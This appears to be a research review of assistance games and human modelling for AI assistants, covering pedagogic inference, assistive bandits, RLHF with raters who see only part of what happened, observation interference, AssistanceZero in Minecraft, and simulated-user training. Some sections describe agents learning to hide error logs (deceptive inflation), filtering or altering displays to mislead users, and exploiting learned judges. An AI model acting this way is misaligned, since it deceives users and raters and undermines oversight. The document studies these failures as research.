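A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may choose her actions partly to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether she is doing this. They call a person literal if she simply does the task and pedagogic if she teaches, and they call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes she is.

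In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts at 50% and sees someone use the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one-third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if she could. If she was only walking to her destination, the pedagogic robot's certainty is unjustified, and it has no reason left to ask her.

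Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is never less harmful than the opposite one. They rank the four possible pairings by the reward that the person and the robot share, and each pairing does at least as well as the one below it:

| Rank | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic | Pedagogic |
| 2 | Pedagogic | Literal |
| 3 | Literal | Literal |
| 4 | Literal | Pedagogic |

The proof compares neighbouring rows. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a teacher, so the first row can't do worse than the second. Teaching improves on ordinary behaviour when the robot is literal, so the second row can't do worse than the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third row can't do worse than the fourth. The result holds in any game with a shared reward. The person needn't teach optimally, as long as her teaching does at least as well with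 a literal robot as her ordinary behaviour would.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, giving eight possible sets of rewards. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others learned that another person would watch their path and then play a separate grid. These participants would receive that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the recorded paths to simulated robots, which had to infer which colours were safe.

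As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot watching literal people did significantly worse than a literal robot watching teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. This was surprising because the pedagogic robot used a model from cognitive science with parameters chosen to match these demonstrations.

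Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

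Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example that better prediction can even make inference worse. In the charity example, suppose three people want a short report and six want a long one. Of those who want a short report, two delete a paragraph and one leaves the draft alone. Of those who want a long report, two leave the draft alone and four add something. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second model wrongly assumes that people who want a long report leave the draft alone two-thirds of the time, so it gives the observed behaviour a quarter of the probability that the accurate model does.

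Under both models, a deletion or an addition reveals the person's preference for certain, so only the preferences of the three people who left the draft alone remain uncertain. If the robot starts at 50-50, the accurate model keeps it there. The inaccurate model moves it to two-thirds in favour of a long report, which happens to match the proportion among these three people. The inaccurate model gives the better estimate because its error cancels an error in the prior, which treats the two groups as equally common. With the correct prior, the accurate model does better. A designer who tests only how well a human model predicts behaviour would miss this effect of the prior.

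*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* takes the other side of the argument. It holds that a robot that expects teaching is easier to control, even when its model of the person is inaccurate. In its block-building game, suppose people want the shape with both remaining blocks at the side 20% of the time, and the robot knows this. The share of games that end with the right shape is then:

| | Person acts as an expert | Person teaches |
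|---|---|---|
| Robot expects an expert | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects a teacher | 60% | 100% |

These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking, and they also illustrate the newer paper's point. The robot that expects an expert never builds the less common shape. With the other robot, an untrained person gets the wrong shape more often, but she can fix that by learning which block to place first. That may be a good trade for someone who will use an assistant for six weeks, but probably not for someone who will use it once.

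The model behind this code also requires a lot of the person, who has to prefer the signalling move because it makes a naive robot slightly more likely to respond well. If she imagines a fairly noisy robot, the signalling move is worth about 0.9 more to her than the alternative, in a game where a perfect result is worth 2. If she imagines one ten times as sensitive to reward, the advantage falls to about 0.0025, which a real person could easily overlook.

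### People who are still finding out what they like

Teachers and experts both know what they want, but the person in Chan and colleagues' assistive multi-armed bandit has to learn what she wants. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown at first. In each round, the person asks for an arm, and the robot sees her request but can pull a different arm. She then sees which arm it pulled and the payoff. The robot never sees the payoffs, so it has to learn about them from her requests.

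The experiments had four arms and 50 rounds, and each pull paid either 1 or 0. Chan and colleagues simulated people with five ways of learning. For each one they trained a neural network to assist, either with the correct model of the person or on the assumption that she already knew the best arm and only slipped occasionally. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot models her learning | Robot assumes she already knows |
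|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payoff, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal rule (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

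A perfectly informed player would earn about 40 on average, so a loss of 3.95 is about a tenth of that. In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot. The exception was the upper-credible-limit rule, which Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour in these tasks. Even there, modelling the person's learning nearly doubled the benefit. The small loss with the near-optimal learner came from imperfect training, since a robot can always do as well as the person by granting every request.

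The damage comes from treating early experiments as settled preferences. Suppose the director tries an infographic once, it happens to turn out badly, and she asks for plain tables from then on. An assistant that assumes she already knows what she likes will keep supplying tables, and neither of them will discover that she would usually have liked infographics. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that always chooses the most requested option can get stuck like this with a person who always picks what has worked best so far. With a person who already knows what she likes, the same robot makes only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the interaction lasts.

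A robot that ignores the person's learning also becomes overconfident. For three of the five kinds of learner, its belief about the payoffs was less accurate after five requests than at the start.

A robot that models the person as still learning can help her learn. In a version of the game where the robot chooses whether to act or let her act, it first tried the arms evenly so that she could see their rewards. It then watched her choices and pulled the arm she seemed to like best. The charity assistant could similarly write early sections in several styles to help the director learn her own tastes. This differs from the preference change discussed earlier because the rewards themselves stay the same.

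The people who are easiest to help aren't always the best learners. Someone who repeats her request after every payoff and changes it after every failure does poorly alone, but her next request shows whether the last one paid off. With help, she lost only slightly more reward than the best unassisted learner did. Across 12 kinds of learner, those whose early requests carried more information about the best option lost less reward when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

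All of these learners were programs the researchers had written, so the correct model was available. When the researchers gave robots the wrong model of learning, assistance often failed. A robot trained for the first learner in the table was the safest choice because it helped all four kinds of suboptimal learner.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far, the person has been able to see what the AI did. A rater who reads a log or a summary often can't. Lang and colleagues model such a rater as noisily rational about what she believes happened. If $o$ is what she sees and $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability she gives to each possible course of events $s$, she compares replies by

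$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the total reward of $s$. Standard RLHF ignores this step and fits the reward as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each course of events always looks the same to her, training then favours the policy whose work looks best to her.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. The following numbers are illustrative. Installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure is worth -5, and hiding errors lowers the value by 1. After a success, the log looks the same whether or not the agent added the command. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software, which is worth 0.

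| What the agent does | True average reward | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.7 |

The person values a hidden failure at −0.6 when its true value is −6, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. She would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% to remove the agent's incentive to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy scores higher by making her overestimate its work more than the best policy would.

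Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the agent's normal logs record only errors, and the rater takes an empty log to mean that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour with her adviser describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when the same sequence of events always looks the same to the rater, a policy that RLHF rates best but that isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that RLHF would reject. The result also applies to DPO.

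A developer could try to fix this by modelling what the rater believes. In four small tests with simulated raters, this produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. But some facts never affect the rater's choices. If she can't tell a clean success from one where the agent hid possible errors, the developer can learn only an average value for the two from her comparisons, however many she makes. In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would not cause the original problem, but developers use raters because nobody has that knowledge.

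### What an optimal assistant may hide

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games resolve drawbacks of RLHF, including incentives for deception. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024; published at a 2025 conference) tests that idea by giving both players a limited view of the world.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it, and she gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.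 Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to keep information from the human if it sees nothing she doesn't see and both play optimally.

An action counts as observation interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Even an assistant that shares the human's goals perfectly can have three reasons to take such an action.

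One reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on something only it knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones work with her other software. If it removes the incompatible versions from the list, any version she picks will work. With five versions and only one that works, filtering raises a random pick's chance of success from 20% to 100%. If she knows the filtering rule, she even learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. The need to filter disappears if the assistant can tell her which version to install, but Emmons and colleagues expect it to remain in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

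The assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that both have ordinary processors. The assistant will have to choose for her later, so it would benefit from knowing whether she prefers machines with graphics processors. It can change the display so that one of the two appears to have them, and see which she picks. A user who believed the display would be misled, and most people would call that deception. The interference helps her only if the later choices matter more than this one. If she and the assistant can exchange messages freely, it can ask her instead, and it no longer has this reason to interfere.

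The last reason is that the human makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better, so its average value to her is 4. If she is noisily rational with $\lambda = 1$, the two documents lead to these averages:

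$$\text{summary: } 4\,\sigma(4) \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \tfrac12\big[\sigma(1) + 7\,\sigma(7)\big] \approx 3.86.$$

The assistant should show her the summary, because she chooses carelessly when she learns that only 1 unit is at stake. But this depends heavily on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the manual gives about 2.60 and the summary 2.39, so the assistant should show her the manual. An assistant with the wrong estimate of how error-prone she is would hide information she could have used. The calculation also leaves out the manual's length, which is the usual reason to prefer a summary.

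Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses among five products and an assistant can hide some of them from her. Each knows different things about the products. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more private information it had, the more useful hiding products became. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, effectively choosing for her.

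Part of Laidlaw and colleagues' claim still holds despite these results, since an assistant whose reward depends on $\theta$ gains nothing by making failed work look successful. But an assistant that shares the human's goal may not be open with her. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even though she sees less of it. Few users of a real assistant know its policy that well, and from the outside they couldn't tell helpful filtering from harmful filtering. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they filter what a user sees and let her turn the filtering off.

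## Experiments with assistance games and standard training

Most of the evidence for assistance games comes from proofs, small grid worlds and simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant in a much larger game, using an algorithm they named AssistanceZero, and then had real people play alongside it.

### A building game with a hidden blueprint

The game is a simplified Minecraft. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although the rules forbid most of them at any one step.

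The reward parameters $\theta$ are the blueprint of a house, which only the human can see. Both players gain a point when either places or breaks a block correctly, and lose a point when either makes a mistake. The houses came from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept a separate set for testing. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information for others, such as adding the final decorations.

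### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Once the human's behaviour is fixed, the assistant faces a POMDP. The researchers first tried PPO, the RL algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it was almost no help when it couldn't. These are average results with a simulated human and houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training:

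| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version after tuning | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

An untrained assistant gets most of its blocks wrong. If it guesses right 30% of the time, each block earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while doing nothing earns 0, so the quickest way for it to improve is to stop building. A block it was 80% sure of would earn 0.6 on average, but it can't become that sure until it has learned to predict the blueprint from the human's moves. PPO has to learn this from the same reward signal, which is very noisy because it includes points from the human's actions and because even a sensible guess can lose a point.

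The best PPO version earned points only for its own blocks and had an extra training signal for placing correct ones. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the goal before planning

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game and the winning condition, but the assistant in the building game isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks will score.

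The AssistanceZero network therefore has four outputs. It suggests an action, estimates future reward, predicts the blueprint and predicts the human's next action. The blueprint prediction gives a probability for each block type at each location, which comes to 11,000 numbers. This is how the system copes with $10^{400}$ possible houses without listing them. Write $h$ for the history so far and $h'$ for the history after both players' next actions. The search estimates the reward of those actions as

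$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h').$$

If the network gives stone an 80% probability at some location, for example, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.6.

The search picks an action for the assistant, samples a human action from the network's prediction, adds the estimated reward and repeats. The network updates its prediction of the blueprint after each sampled human action, so the search can in principle favour an action because the human's response will be informative about the blueprint.

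During training, the researchers know the true blueprint, so they can train the blueprint prediction on it directly. They also train the suggested actions to match those the search selects. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search. But a version of the network that kept no record of earlier steps made no net contribution to the house.

### Eight models of a human player

Training AssistanceZero requires a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games in which five people built houses. The person built alone in nine games, and an experienced player helped in the other nine without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight models of human behaviour.

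Two models learned through RL to build houses by themselves, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version approximates noisily rational choice. Three others learned to imitate the recorded players from the solo games, the assisted games or both. The last three used piKL, which starts from the moves an imitation model is likely to make and uses tree search to favour those that make progress on the house.

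The following table covers both RL models and the versions of the other two methods that used all 18 games. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts real players' moves, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross entropy, people building alone | Share of the house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
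| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted their moves poorly. The imitation model predicted moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL model did well on both measures. When the researchers trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the other human models, the piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. In this game, assuming that people are noisily rational made the assistant less useful. At most a few hours of recordings were enough to produce a better human model, though Minecraft moves are far easier to imitate than six weeks of editing by a charity director.

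### The assistant against its rivals

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two other assistants. The first was similar to code autocomplete. It learned to predict a builder's moves without seeing the blueprint, from 10,000 simulated games, and acted when it was confident of the next move. The second started from this network and learned to imitate the expert assistant in the nine recorded games. This corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning stage of RLHF. With the piKL human, the results were:

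| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the human's work by about 27%, and the fine-tuned assistant by less than 2%.

The researchers then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they were working with. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average helpfulness ratings were 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. People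 also needed significantly fewer block actions to finish the house with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

### How far the Minecraft result goes

The experiment had no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF trains one agent, whereas this game has two. Raters would also have to compare single actions, as they compare single replies from a language model, and more than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements. A rater would struggle to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues add that supervised fine-tuning alone often performs close to RLHF in language models.

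These reasons explain why the usual language-model version of RLHF would have been awkward, but RLHF doesn't have to compare single actions. Raters could have watched two short recordings of an assistant at work and picked the better one, as in the 2017 experiments. Without a test like that, the experiment shows that AssistanceZero beats imitation in this game, but not whether it would beat RLHF.

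Continued human input can't explain the difference between AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned assistant, because both saw everything the human did during the game. The cause must be how the researchers trained them. AssistanceZero practised helping in simulation and learned from the true blueprints, while the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to imitate. It might have done much better with thousands of such games. PPO's failure also shows that scoring an assistant on a hidden goal isn't enough by itself, since the PPO assistant was scored on the same goal.

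Each blueprint stayed the same throughout a game, so the experiment didn't test preference drift. Participants could also see the blueprint at any time, whereas the charity director may not know what she wants until she has read a draft. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they used the same blocks and scoring rule as the training houses. The results are good evidence that the assistant can infer a new goal of a familiar kind, but they don't show what happens when a person cares about something the designers left out of $\theta$.

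### A version for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a way to train language models as assistance games. The actions would be chat messages, and $\theta$ would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. A second language model would be given the description and play the user. At the end of the conversation, a third model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, hidden test cases could replace the description.

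This would keep an assistance game's incentive to ask questions. The assistant would also gain less by misleading the simulated user, because the judge knows the real task. But the judge is still a learned source of reward, so an assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, but a developer can't write them for a report to a charity's board.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had already built something similar. They used GPT-4o-mini to play users with hidden goals and trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to help them edit documents, write code and solve maths problems. To score a reply $m$, they simulated the next few turns and scored the whole conversation:

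$$\text{score}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{past turns},\, m,\, \text{future turns}\mid g)\big].$$

Here $g$ is the hidden goal. The reward $R^*$ combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a function that looked complete but also deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. When the judge scored only the immediate reply, the wrong function scored higher than the question. When the score included two or three future turns, the question scored much higher.

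Wu and colleagues tested this difference more broadly on the document task. They trained versions of the model on immediate rewards and on rewards that included the next one, two or three turns. Training on the forward-looking rewards led to documents closer to the target, shorter conversations and more engagement. This test is valuable because it varies the number of future turns included in the reward while keeping the model and the simulated user the same. It doesn't compare human raters with simulated ones, since neither kind of training used new human judgements.

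Training improved performance on the tasks moderately. A trained version of the model solved 16.5% of the maths problems and 13% of the coding problems, compared with 12.5% and 11% for the best prompted version of the original model. The trained model also asked more questions than it needed to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

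In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Users of the trained model spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the version prompted to ask questions. About 57% of the trained model's users rated their document as very good, compared with 39% of the original model's users. The paper reports this difference of 17.6 percentage points as a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. Some users complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

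### When the simulated user is unrealistic

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary chatbot told to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. The judges could see the user's intent, which was hidden from the assistant.

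Training with the role-playing chatbot raised the assistant's score with that chatbot from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared replies side by side while working on a piece of writing, they preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing chatbot 57.3% of the time.

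The failure resembles reward overoptimisation, except that the assistant has learned to suit a faulty model of the human, even when the judges know the true intent. The likely reason, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), is that chatbots trained to be good assistants also make unusually cooperative and well-organised users. A larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve Suh and colleagues' assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised its win rate against the original from about 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real requests.

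These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, who also used a role-playing simulator but found clear benefits for real users. Suh and colleagues modelled their user study on Wu and colleagues' study and used the same kinds of writing task. But the two projects used different language models, rewards and ways of measuring preference, so it isn't clear which difference might explain the conflicting results.

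*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a user simulator that could learn to score well on covering its task by putting every detail in the first message. An assistant trained with this simulator would never need to ask questions. To prevent this, the training also rewards the simulator for natural behaviour.

Another approach takes the reward from the simulated user's own reaction. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained this way did better on a benchmark than those trained with a separate judge, and the training needed much less computation. But this approach may weaken the protection against deception in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, because an assistant can get a higher reward by misleading the simulated user.

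### Rewarding the right questions

A simpler way to train an assistant to ask questions is to start with a complete request and remove parts of it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did this for image generation by splitting detailed image descriptions into separate facts, hiding some of them and rewriting the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the assistant couldn't count on asking every question.

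The assistant then wrote its own description of the image, and a judge checked which hidden facts it had recovered. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hidden facts, $w_i$ is the importance of fact $i$, and $\chi_i$ is 1 if the assistant recovered it and 0 if it didn't, the recovered share is

$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} w_i\,\chi_i}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} w_i}.$$

Suppose someone applied this to the charity report and hid three facts: the page limit (weight 0.9), the intended readers (weight 0.6) and the chart style (weight 0.1). An assistant that asked only about the page limit would score 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, while one that asked only about the chart style would score 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06.

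In a preregistered study, 76 people used the assistants in 456 sessions to reproduce reference images. Training produced significantly closer matches with fewer questions and less time. These results are better evidence than higher scores with a simulated user. The study was also larger than the five-person study that accompanied UserRL, an earlier system for training with simulated users.

The importance weights made little difference, since scores with and without them were almost perfectly correlated and ranked every evaluation the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant learned to recover missing details, but is weaker evidence that it learned which ones matter most. As in Minecraft, participants had a fixed target in front of them.

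None of these user studies compared the new training with an equal amount of extra RLHF on human comparisons. They also started from existing language models. Suh and colleagues' model, for example, had already been instruction-tuned, so its improvement came on top of standard training. These assistants don't keep an explicit probability for each possible goal. Whatever they infer about the user stays inside the network, as in an ordinary chatbot.

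### Helping without guessing the goal

A rival approach avoids inferring what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, meaning how much her actions affect what happens later. The objective is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the human's action reveals about that state.

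Suppose the director is equally likely to make either of two edits. Her choice carries one bit of information about the finished report if the edits lead to different reports, and none if the assistant will overwrite the chapter either way. The assistant can increase the total information her choices carry by leaving her edits alone, or by doing groundwork that gives her more ways to finish the report.

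The objective contains no $\theta$, so the assistant can't pursue an outdated estimate of her preferences. The method outperformed earlier empowerment methods on small grids and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

But a person can have more influence without getting what they want. An assistant that correctly finished the whole report would leave the director little to decide, so it could score lower on influence than one that gave her a choice about every paragraph, even if she would much rather have the finished report.

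The 2024 paper answers part of this objection with a proof that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for average reward, provided that the assistant looks far enough ahead. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts this result to a language model acting alone, and writes it as

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward over many possible goals, $\beta$ measures how rational the agent is and $e$ is Euler's number. The original proof assumes that the human is noisily rational and that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The director's goals aren't spread this evenly, since almost every possible sequence of words would make a useless report. We also can't infer much about the one goal she has from a guarantee about the average goal.

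Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, they cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next words and symbols were. They kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four words or symbols have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the first three have a combined probability of 0.77 and all four have 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three and stop.

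Training the new assistant required no ratings or simulated user. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, but the result suggests that an assistant can be more useful just by stopping earlier.

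Stopping at unpredictable points worked better here than in Minecraft, where the autocomplete assistant also acted only when it was confident and built about 2% of the house. Software can help a programmer by typing the line she was about to type, but a builder benefits more from a partner who works on another wall, which requires knowing something about the house. Ellis and colleagues regard empowerment as a special case of an assistance game in which influence replaces the unknown reward. Their method suits tasks where the routine parts are the same whatever the person wants.

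### Practical obstacles

Lawrence Chan, who led the work on the assistive bandit, later assessed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thinks it matters that people often discover their preferences through experience, but worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting. The simulated humans were unrealistic, and the paper had no data from real people. He would now replace several theorems and some experiments with one simple application to human data.

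His more basic concern is that the paper doesn't explain how to build a practical assistant for someone who is still learning what she likes. Chan and colleagues used deep RL to train a recurrent network, which has memory, to solve the whole problem. This was enough when there were four options to choose from. A similar approach failed in Minecraft, even though the human there knew exactly what she wanted. If she were still learning, the assistant would also have to track her current beliefs about her own preferences, so the hidden state would be much larger than $\theta$ alone.

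AssistanceZero made progress by learning to predict the blueprint directly, but this requires thousands of practice games in which the designer knows the right answer. To run these games, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simulator that is about 100 times faster than Minecraft. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a charity's board, so a developer would have to use language models to invent the tasks, play the director and judge the reports. An error in any of these roles could teach the assistant something false about real users.

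A realistic simulated user may become less realistic during training, because the assistant changes and produces conversations unlike those the simulator was trained on. Suh and colleagues trained their main simulator on conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and people may react differently to an assistant that asks more questions. They suggest, among other remedies, retraining the simulator repeatedly. If each round used fresh conversations with the latest assistant, developers would need new human data every time, much as they do for iterated RLHF.
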